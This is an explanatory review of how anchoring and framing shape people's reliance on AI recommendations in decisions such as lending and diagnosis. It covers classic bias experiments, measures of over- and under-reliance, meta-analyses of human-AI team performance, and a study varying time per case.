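# Anchoring and framing in decisions made with AI: effects on effort and reliance

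## Joint decisions with AI, and what anchoring and framing mean

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person looks at a case, receives a prediction or recommendation from the AI, and makes the final decision. Banks use such systems to manage credit risk, doctors use them to help with diagnosis from images, and judges consult risk scores when they sentence. Two psychological effects, anchoring and framing, affect how well this works. Anchoring is the pull of a final judgement towards a value the person saw beforehand. Framing is the influence that the wording of a choice or fact has on a person's judgement. Psychologists documented both in earlier studies of people deciding without AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

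A loan officer might review an applicant's income, debts and repayment history alongside an AI's recommendation to decline the loan. The officer decides whether to approve it and is responsible for the result. In their research review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) call this advisory AI. They distinguish it from systems that act alone and from an intermediate arrangement in which the AI acts unless a human overseer steps in.

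In the AI-first order, the officer sees "decline" before forming a view. In the person-first order, the officer reads the file and commits to an answer before seeing the recommendation. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied the AI-first order because the AI's answer may become an anchor in that order, and contrasted it with earlier work that made people deliberate before seeing the prediction. In the person-first order, the officer's own first answer is also an anchor, and it may keep the final decision from moving toward good advice.

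An AI can also give advice once or repeatedly. The loan officer gets one recommendation per file. *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023) describes a task with repeated turns. In each turn, the person sets one dial, an AI helper sets another, and a score for the joint setting appears. The person then chooses whether to take another turn, so they also have to decide how long to keep searching. The framing of the score changed how people worked with the helper.

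### Anchoring

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Participants spun down a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recounts that the wheel was rigged to stop only at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A meaningless 55-point difference between the anchors therefore produced a 20-point difference between the estimates, over a third as large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

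An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. In the same article, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explain that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result. Estimates were higher for the descending sequence because its first few numbers give a larger product.

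The form of a question can also supply an anchor. One group considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and for each named a value that they would give 9 to 1 odds the true figure was above, or below. A second group received the median of these values for each quantity and stated the odds. Without bias, their odds should also have been about 9 to 1. Their median was 3 to 1, closer to the even odds from which people may naturally start.

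The wheel's number has nothing to do with the United Nations, so any pull it has on people's estimates is an error. Most anchors outside the laboratory do bear on the question. Collins gives the example of asking whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 45 when he died, or older or younger than 75. A listener may reasonably assume that the questioner picked the number for a reason. Similarly, someone pricing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. An AI recommendation is usually much more like that sale price than like the wheel's number. Researchers have since tested AI answers as anchors. When reading those tests, it helps to distinguish anchoring, which is the pull itself, from anchoring bias, which is only the part of the pull that the anchor's information does not justify.

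### Why people stop adjusting

Tversky and Kahneman held that people begin at the anchor and adjust, usually by too little. In the account of Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), people keep moving away from the anchor until they reach an estimate that seems good enough. On the United Nations question, someone starting from 65 might reject 65 and 55 before settling on 45, while someone starting from 10 might settle on 25. Both stop at the edge of their plausible range closest to the anchor, and the less they know, the wider that range is.

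*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) found that when people adjusted from an anchor they had produced themselves, they stopped once they reached a plausible value, unless they were both able and willing to search for a better one. For example, a person asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100 °C and work down. If the finding is right, insufficient adjustment comes partly from a lack of effort, and anything that makes effort easier or more worthwhile should help.

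Stopping early can be reasonable because thinking takes time. A person who wants to minimize the combined loss from error and time spent will often stop while the anchor still has some influence. Under this resource-rational account, a strategy is rational if it makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity, even when its answers are statistically biased.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested it with a bus timetable. Participants learned how late a bus tended to run, saw when a passenger had reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger would get on a bus. Each prediction started at 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 10 points for every unit of error, in some they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in others they lost points for both or for neither. To measure adjustment, the researchers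 fitted a line to the predictions,

x̂ = α + βx

where x is the correct time and x̂ the prediction. The slope β is the share of the distance from the anchor to the correct value that people covered: 0 means that they never left the anchor, and 1 that they left it behind completely. The anchor implied by the line is α / (1 − β).

In the first experiment people formed their own anchors. In the second, the researchers supplied one by asking beforehand whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. The average adjustments were these:

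| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Charging people for time cut their average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% when they generated their own anchors, and from 37.2% to 28.2% when anchors were supplied. Charging for error increased adjustment in both experiments. The supplied anchors shifted predictions, which averaged 12.06 minutes after a high anchor and 10.03 minutes after a low one.

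These are small online samples, with 24 and 43 people left after exclusions, but the effects go in the direction the account predicts. The levels in the table are harder to interpret because the correct time on each trial was partly a matter of chance. Even a perfect forecaster could not have tracked it fully, so β would have stayed below 100%. The comparison between rows is therefore better evidence than any single figure. The experiments also used only two penalties for time and two for error, so they cannot show whether people tune their effort finely or merely switch between a fast mode and a slow one, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge.

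Incentives worked here, although they failed with the wheel. One possible reason, suggested by the experiments of Simmons and colleagues, is that extra effort helps only when people know which way to adjust. Someone who doesn't know whether 65 is too high or too low can think for a long time without getting closer to the right answer.

Some evidence does not fit the view that people adjust away from an anchor but stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if adjustment takes time, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Four studies with 898 participants did not find this. In the two studies that replaced the usual typed estimate with a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring disappeared. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model, but they still expect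 some kind of adjustment model to prove correct. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication of Epley and Gilovich's experiments and one mixed result: anchoring itself held up, but the factors thought to strengthen or weaken it did not hold up well.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes another explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel too large. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a smaller distance of the anchor. Selective accessibility is another possible explanation, in which a person uses the evidence that supports a particular answer and passes over the rest. A loan officer, for example, would read the file for reasons to decline.

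Anchoring is among the best established effects in psychology, but its cause is still disputed, which makes it harder to design a decision process that reduces it. If people anchor because they give up accuracy to save time, then more time and higher stakes should weaken the effect. If they anchor because they avoid large adjustments from the anchor or read selectively, an extra ten seconds per file may not help.

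### Framing

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, define a decision frame as a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies involved in a choice. The frame depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's norms and habits. In their best-known example, people imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes.

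One group of 152 people read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A and 28% chose B. A second group of 155 people read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option, C, and 78% chose the gamble, D.

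C describes the same outcome as A, and D the same outcomes as B. This assumes that "200 people will be saved" means the other 400 die, which the text doesn't state. The respondents were students answering classroom questionnaires, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Describing the same outcomes once as gains and once as losses is called gain-loss framing.

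Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, and that each further unit of change counts for less. Going from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels like a bigger change than going from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Losing 600 likewise feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so people prefer a two-in-three chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain. Losses also weigh more than gains of equal size.

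Framing can lose people money as well as make their choices inconsistent. In another problem, 150 people made two choices side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) picked the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750 and so is better whether they win or lose. When the researchers showed 86 other people the combined options, all of them chose the better one. People who make decisions one at a time, as a loan officer does with files, may never see the combined result.

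Attribute framing is simpler. It involves no gamble and describes a single property in positive or negative terms. Levin, Schnittjer and Thee (1988), in *Information framing effects in social and personal decisions*, told some people that a new medical treatment had a "50% success rate" and others that it had a "50% failure rate". Although the two rates are equivalent, those who heard about success rated the treatment as more effective and were more willing to recommend it, including to their own families.

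In the article's other experiment, people who read that 65% of students had cheated in college rated cheating as more common than people who read that 35% had never cheated. But the wording did not change how likely they said they were to turn in a cheater or to change their own answers in an exam. A frame can therefore change people's evaluations without changing what they say they would do. Describing an AI system as "80% correct" or "20% wrong" is the same kind of choice, and if people rated the system higher under the first description, that would not show that they follow its advice more often.

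Results on framing looked contradictory for years. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) attributes this to researchers using one word for different things. It distinguishes risky choice framing, as in the disease problem, from attribute framing and from goal framing, which concerns how persuasive a message is. Framing and anchoring are less distinct than their names suggest. The 1988 article explained its framing effects with a model of anchoring and adjustment, in which the label gives the starting point.

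### Reliance, offloading and attitudes to algorithms

Reliance means letting the AI's output determine or shift one's decision. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A loan officer who distrusts the system may still follow it because overruling it requires filling in a form.

Over-reliance is following the AI when the information available to the person favoured not following it. Suppose the file contains a letter showing that the default on record belongs to someone else of the same name, and the AI had no access to the letter. An officer who reads it and still follows the AI's recommendation to decline has over-relied. Under-reliance is overruling the AI when the available information favoured following it, as when an officer has only a hunch to set against an AI with a strong record on similar files. Both are judged by what the person could know at the time, so following a recommendation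 that later proves wrong is not necessarily a mistake.

Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to an outside aid to save effort, as people do with calculators and shopping lists. It often accompanies over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. An officer who accepts the AI's answers on routine files, where it is known to be better than the staff, offloads much of the work without over-relying. Another officer might study a file for twenty minutes and still persuade themselves to accept a recommendation that the letter contradicts.

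Automation bias is an older term for over-reliance on automated aids, which Rastogi and colleagues attribute to blind trust in automation. Anchoring concerns the starting point of a judgement and does not require trust, since the number on the wheel influenced people who did not trust it. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. As Collins points out, when the decision is yes or no, an observer can see only whether the person disagreed with the AI. An officer who started from the AI's "decline" and adjusted too little leaves the same record as one who defers to the system unless something is plainly wrong.

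Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, and algorithm appreciation is a readiness to give it weight, often more than the same advice would get from a person. Gurney and colleagues cite classic studies that found strong aversion and later ones that found growing openness. The preference can also depend on the task. In an experiment that Baines and colleagues describe, people preferred a human adviser for naming the emotion on a photographed face and an AI adviser for doing a sum. Baines and colleagues also report that people tend to hold past mistakes against an AI more than against a human, and that the way the adviser is introduced may explain why people use AI advice in some studies and discount it in others.

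Aversion tends to produce under-reliance and appreciation over-reliance, but whether either is an error depends on how good the advice was. If a system has a poor record on self-employed applicants, discounting its advice about one of them is sound judgement. Collins thinks that in statistical prediction people more often anchor too little on the AI than too much, because the model usually predicts better than an unaided person, and people who are allowed to alter its forecasts tend to alter them too much.

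## Setting a standard for when following the AI is a mistake

Suppose an audit finds that a bank's loan officers agree with the AI on 95% of files. The officers may have stopped reading them, but the AI may also be very good, or most files may be so easy that anyone would reach the same answer. The auditor can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. To judge the officers, the auditor needs to know how often someone who used the available information well would have agreed with the AI.

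### A benchmark for yes-no questions

Take an officer who is right on 65% of files when working alone, and an AI that the bank describes as 85% accurate. Every file has two possible answers. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on the files the officer gets wrong. Over 10,000 files, the expected counts are:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
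|---|---|---|
| AI right | 5,525 | 2,975 |
| AI wrong | 975 | 525 |

They disagree on 3,950 files, and the AI is right on 2,975 of those, or about 75%. With p for the AI's accuracy and h for the person's, the general formula is

P(AI right, given disagreement) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h]

An officer with no other information should follow the AI on every disagreement, which produces an agreement rate of 100% without any bias. An officer who never looked at the AI's answer would still match it on 6,050 files, or 60.5%.

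If the AI's true accuracy is instead 58.3%, the probability that it is right in a disagreement falls to about 0.43, and the officer should keep their own answer. There was a similar gap between stated and true accuracy in the pass-fail experiments that told participants the AI was 85% accurate. Collins argues that people who follow an AI because of such a figure are acting on a reasonable but false starting belief about its accuracy, rather than showing bias. The false figure still causes real harm.

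People should still revise the belief as evidence comes in, but the officer has little evidence to use without learning the correct answers. Disagreements would rise from 39.5% of files to 47.5%, or from about 16 in 40 files to 19, and chance could easily produce that difference.

In disagreements, the more accurate party is right more often even if the two parties' errors are not independent, because files that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Overlap between their errors changes only the size of the advantage. If the officer and the 85%-accurate AI were both right on 60% of files instead of 55.25%, the AI would be right in 83% of disagreements instead of 75%.

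Independence matters more when the person and the AI agree. In the example, their shared answer is right 91% of the time if their errors are independent, and 86% of the time with the larger overlap. Someone who ignores the overlap will be too confident. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists treated the AI's signal as independent of their own, but also gave it too little weight. The AI's predictions did not improve their average performance.

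A single accuracy figure for each party is a crude standard, because some files are easier than others. Suppose the officer has found the letter showing that the recorded default belongs to someone else, and that officers are right nine times in ten when they are this sure. If the officer then disagrees with the AI, which is right 85% of the time, the probability that the AI is right is only 0.39. The officer should follow the AI on a file only if their own chance of being right on that file is lower than the AI's.

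The costs of errors can also change the best action. Suppose approving a loan that defaults costs five times as much as turning away a good customer. The officer should then accept an AI's recommendation to decline even if it has only a 43% chance of being right, because the expected cost is 0.57 × 1 = 0.57 for declining and 0.43 × 5 = 2.15 for approving.

### Measuring how far a judgement moves

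For numerical judgements made in the person-first order, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

An officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 25%. The officer has moved 5 of the possible 20 points toward the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.25.

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on the quality of the two estimates. If both are correct on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of

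v(person) / [v(person) + v(AI)]

where v is the variance of each party's errors. Equally good estimates deserve equal weight, 0.5 each. If the AI's typical error is half the officer's, its variance is a quarter as large and it deserves a weight of 0.8, so an officer at 0.25 is under-relying. A number from a wheel of fortune deserves 0.

Averages of this measure can mislead. If half the officers ignore the AI and half copy it, the average weight is 0.5, which describes none of them. The weight can also become very large when the advice is close to the first answer. An officer who starts at 20%, is advised 21% and ends at 25% has a weight of 5. If the advice equals the first answer, the weight is undefined, even though the officer may rightly have become more confident.

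In the AI-first order there is no initial answer to put into the formula. Researchers can instead show different anchors to different groups and compare the results:

anchoring index = (high-group median − low-group median) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

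Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) developed a way to choose comparable anchors for different questions. A calibration group estimates each quantity without seeing an anchor, and the researchers then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. They can also convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group, which lets them pool results from questions about distances and populations.

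An anchoring index of 0.36 is too high when the anchor comes from the wheel and too low when it comes from an AI whose estimate deserves a weight of 0.8. The index also describes groups, so it can't be used to identify which officers moved too far toward the anchor.

A shifted estimate may not change what anyone does, so anyone interested in decisions has to measure them directly. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found large anchoring effects on judgements of risk, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not differ in their treatment choices. One possible reason is that both groups' estimates fell on the same side of the threshold for choosing treatment.

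### Agreement rates and accuracy

For yes-no questions, it helps to split the agreement rate in two. Let a_right be the share of the AI's correct answers that the person accepts, and a_wrong the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. Then

team accuracy = p × a_right + (1 − p) × (1 − a_wrong)

The first term covers correct AI answers that people accept, and the second covers wrong AI answers that they reject. The formula works only when there are two options, because with four, a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

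Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how little the overall rate reveals. In their example an AI is right on 7 cases out of 10, and the person accepts 7 of its 10 answers. There are four ways to do this:

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 70% | 80% |
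| 5 | 2 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 70% | 40% |

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones and accepts 70% of each should expect to be right 58% of the time. That person would do better to accept every answer and be right 70% of the time.

Rejecting too many answers can make it impossible to beat the AI. If the AI is right on 90 cases out of 100, a person who rejects 21 of its answers can correct at most 10 errors and must introduce at least 11. For an AI with accuracy p, the person must agree with it more than 2p − 1 of the time for the team to do better than the AI alone. That threshold is 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 40% for one that is right 70% of the time. Requiring reviewers to show their independence by overruling a strong system more often could therefore guarantee a worse result than using the AI alone.

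In small samples, a team can also beat the AI by luck. If a person accepts 7 of the 10 answers at random, the team has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance at about 31% when there are 100 cases, the AI is 60% accurate and the person accepts 95% of its answers. Someone who follows the AI almost every time and rejects a few answers at random can therefore seem to be catching its errors.

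The same gain in accuracy can come from opposite changes in behaviour. If people accept half the answers of a 70% accurate AI at random, they are right half the time. One kind of explanation might make them accept only 30% of the answers, all of them correct. Another might make them accept 90% and reject only correct answers. Both would raise accuracy to 60%. Judged by accuracy alone, the two explanations would be equally good, although the first taught people to recognise correct answers and the second made them follow the AI almost blindly.

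Schoeffer and colleagues applied this analysis to an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right in about 67.4% of cases. Participants accepted 85.9% of its recommendations and made the right decision in 61.5% of cases. They accepted a wrong recommendation in 28.5% of all cases, rejected a correct one in 10.0% and rejected a wrong one in only 4.1%.

Schoeffer and colleagues call this over-reliance because they apply the term to any agreement rate above the AI's accuracy. That standard differs from asking what the available information favoured, and here it wrongly suggests that participants should have accepted fewer recommendations. Accepting every recommendation would have raised accuracy to about 67%. Participants would have done worse if they had rejected more recommendations while remaining as poor at choosing which to reject.

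Team accuracy has its own weakness as a test of judgement, because it scores people by outcomes. The officer who follows the 85%-accurate AI in every disagreement has an a_wrong of 100%, which would look terrible in an audit. Yet if the officer knew only the two accuracy figures, they could not have done better.

### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the research. When a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers look at the individual errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which they call over-reliance.

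Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting the AI's answer when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, mixes up two tasks. A person has to judge how likely the AI is to be right and then choose well given that belief. An officer who thinks a 58% accurate AI is 85% accurate can choose sensibly given that belief and still lose money. Another officer may know the AI's accuracy exactly but still choose badly because they misunderstand what each error costs.

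These problems need different remedies. Accuracy figures, or help with judging individual cases, may correct a false belief but won't help someone who has misunderstood the stakes. The mistake may also be the researcher's, if participants care about something the scoring leaves out.

Guo and colleagues' framework assumes that a person records an answer before seeing the AI's and then chooses between the two. The reliance level is how often the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. They compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

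An invented example shows how this works. An officer and an AI disagree on 100 files. In 50 of them the officer has a document that the AI lacks, and the officer is right on 35 of those. In the other 50 the AI is right on 45. The officer follows the AI on 60 files, 40 without the document and 20 with it. If the AI's accuracy within each group is the same on the files where the officer follows it as on the rest, the expected scores are:

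| Way of deciding | Correct files |
|---|---|
| Always follow the party with the better overall record (the baseline) | 60 |
| Follow the AI only on the 50 files without the document (the benchmark) | 80 |
| Follow the AI on 60 files, chosen as well as possible | 76 |
| What the officer did | 64 |

Using the information perfectly would gain 80 − 60 = 20 files over the baseline. The officer's reliance loss, from following the AI at the wrong rate, is (80 − 76)/20 = 0.2. The discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong files, is (76 − 64)/20 = 0.6. The officer beats the baseline but follows the AI too often. However, three quarters of the lost files come from poor discrimination, so a warning to trust the AI less would address the smaller problem.

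Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The re-analysis showed that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

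In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the best possible combination of their answers and the AI's would have improved little on the AI alone. Failing to beat the AI in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement.

The third re-analysis covers an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, some in the AI-first order and others in the person-first order. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. When Guo and colleagues re-analyzed the experiment, they found a lower reliance loss in the person-first order but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, where answering first brought people's rate of agreement with the AI closer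 to the AI's accuracy but made them worse at choosing which answers to accept. Answering first may correct how often people follow the AI without helping them see when it is wrong.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written questions. The main calculations in the re-analyses assume that an ideal decision-maker could have foreseen every observed outcome, which sets the benchmark too high and can inflate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. Their framework also covers only choices between two answers, not cases where an officer settles on a number between their own and the AI's.

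The size of a loss also doesn't show what caused it. An officer may follow the AI too often because they overrate it or because they misjudge the costs, and both add to the reliance loss. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask people how likely they think the AI is to be right.

### Mistakes in both directions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The analysis reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation.

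Teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Compared with the better of the two alone, teams did worse on decision tasks (g = −0.27) and better on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), though that gain was not significantly different from zero.

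One of the included papers used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the human-AI team scored 69%. On bird images, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the evidence that much of the loss comes from poor choices about when to trust it.

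Results varied widely between experiments, and the average may already have been changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the AI systems studied also predate current generative AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis that covers generative AI, used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

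Neither synthesis measured reliance, so a loss in their figures could come from following the AI too much, too little or on the wrong cases. Some of the loss may not come from a mistake. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that, past a certain threshold, combining a person's confidence with an AI's cannot beat the better of the two.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) gives clearer evidence of under-reliance. In its first study, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with bonuses for accuracy. They could use a statistical model and were told that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the group that had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose to use them. This rose to 76% in a group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73%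 in a group that could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely. Both of these groups made smaller errors than the first, mainly because more of them used the model.

In a second study with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many chose the model. Among those who could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, compared with 68% of those who could adjust it by only 2 and 47% of those who could not adjust it.

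Another group in the first study saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as they liked. Their answers were 8.18 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.66 for people who had not seen the model's forecasts. Comparing the two groups gives a rough weight of advice of 1 − 8.18/18.66, or 0.56. Dietvorst and colleagues think the people who saw the forecasts anchored on the model, and that this protected them from very large errors.

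The adjustments themselves did not improve the model's forecasts. Collins re-plotted the data for people who had chosen the model and found that those who could adjust its forecasts by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as the unadjusted model. Those who could overrule half of its forecasts did worse than the model.

It is harder to say that everyone who refused the model made a mistake, because they knew its average error but not their own. A miss of 17.5 percentiles sounds poor to someone who doesn't know that their own forecasts will miss by more. A benchmark for forecasts needs both errors, just as the benchmark for yes-no questions needs both p and h. A designer who publishes only the AI's accuracy leaves out how accurate people are on their own, which they also need to know.

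In other experiments, people followed the AI when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but did not significantly raise it on those the AI got wrong. People who directly saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

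People can make both errors in the same task. In the question-answering experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them on 1.7%. The paper cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues that found that under-reliance is the more common error across human-AI systems. It also cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match the AI's suggestions.

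## Testing whether an AI's answer acts as an anchor

A physician who changes a correct diagnosis to match an AI's suggestion may have anchored on it, starting from the AI's answer and adjusting too little, or may have had good reason to defer, knowing the AI's record. Rastogi and colleagues tried to isolate anchoring by building a mathematical model of a biased decision-maker and running two online experiments that varied how long people had for each case. The resource-rational account holds that people stay close to the AI's answer because moving away from it takes effort. If so, extra time should help them move further from it.

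### A model of biased judgement

The model begins with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A person choosing between two answers has the data in the file, the AI's output, and a prior, meaning how likely each answer seemed before they looked at either. An unbiased person multiplies the three together. Rastogi and colleagues give each one an exponent:

P(answer | data, AI output) ∝ P(data | answer)^α × P(AI output | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

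The sign ∝ means that the results for the two answers still need to be scaled to add up to 1. An exponent of 1 gives a factor its proper weight, 0 removes it, and anything above 1 exaggerates it. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* (Matsumori, Koike and Matsumoto, 2018) introduced this approach, using exponents on the prior and the evidence to describe many kinds of biased judgement. Rastogi and colleagues added the term for the AI.

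In this model, anchoring means that the weight on the AI's answer (β) is above 1, with less weight on the data (α) and the prior (γ). A γ above 1 represents confirmation bias, in which people cling to what they already believed. A distorted α represents selective use of the evidence. A negative β means that a person moves away from the AI's answer because the AI's support for it looks weak.

Suppose a person has to predict whether a student will pass or fail a class. Half of all students pass, and this student's record is four times as likely to belong to someone who passes as to someone who fails. The AI predicts a fail. If it is right 70% of the time for both kinds of student, its prediction favours a fail by 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. The unbiased odds of a pass are then 4 / 2.33 = 1.71, a probability of 63%, so the person should overrule the AI. If β is 2, the odds become 4 / 2.33² = 0.73,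 and the person predicts a fail. The same happens for any β above about 1.64.

Anchoring is only one way to arrive at "fail" here:

| The person | Probability of a pass | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Has no bias and believes the AI is 70% accurate | 63% | Pass |
| Overweights the AI (β = 2) | 42% | Fail |
| Underweights the file (α = 0.5) | 46% | Fail |
| Has no bias and believes the AI is 85% accurate | 41% | Fail |

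Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring bias by how often people agree with the AI. The more weight people give the AI's answer, which the model represents as β, the more often they choose it, and with an infinite β they always do. People agree with the AI some of the time even at β = 1, and anchoring bias is any agreement above that level. They recognise that the measure is useful only on cases where the person has a reason to answer differently. As the table shows, the person's use of the file and their belief about the AI's accuracy must also stay fixed.

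### The first experiment: more time per case

Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. For each student, they saw ten facts, such as weekly study hours, absences, past failures and the parents' education. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used the same ten facts.

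Participants first trained on 15 students, making a prediction for each one before seeing the correct answer and the AI's prediction. Bar charts showed how each fact related to passing. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and picked the 15 students so that its accuracy on them matched that figure. The AI's actual accuracy was 70.8% on the full training data and 66.5% on the test data.

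The test had 36 student cases, and this time participants saw the AI's prediction together with the facts before they answered. The researchers reversed the AI's prediction in eight cases. They chose ones where the AI had been right with a stated probability between 60% and 80%, so that a trained participant would have some chance of noticing the error. They reversed only eight because people might stop trusting an AI that made many obvious mistakes. With the reversals, the predictions shown to participants were right 58.3% of the time.

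Each participant worked through four blocks of nine cases. The time per case was fixed within a block at 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. Everyone saw the same cases in the same order, but the order of the time limits was randomized for each person. This keeps differences between people, and any growing distrust of the AI during the test, from being mistaken for an effect of time.

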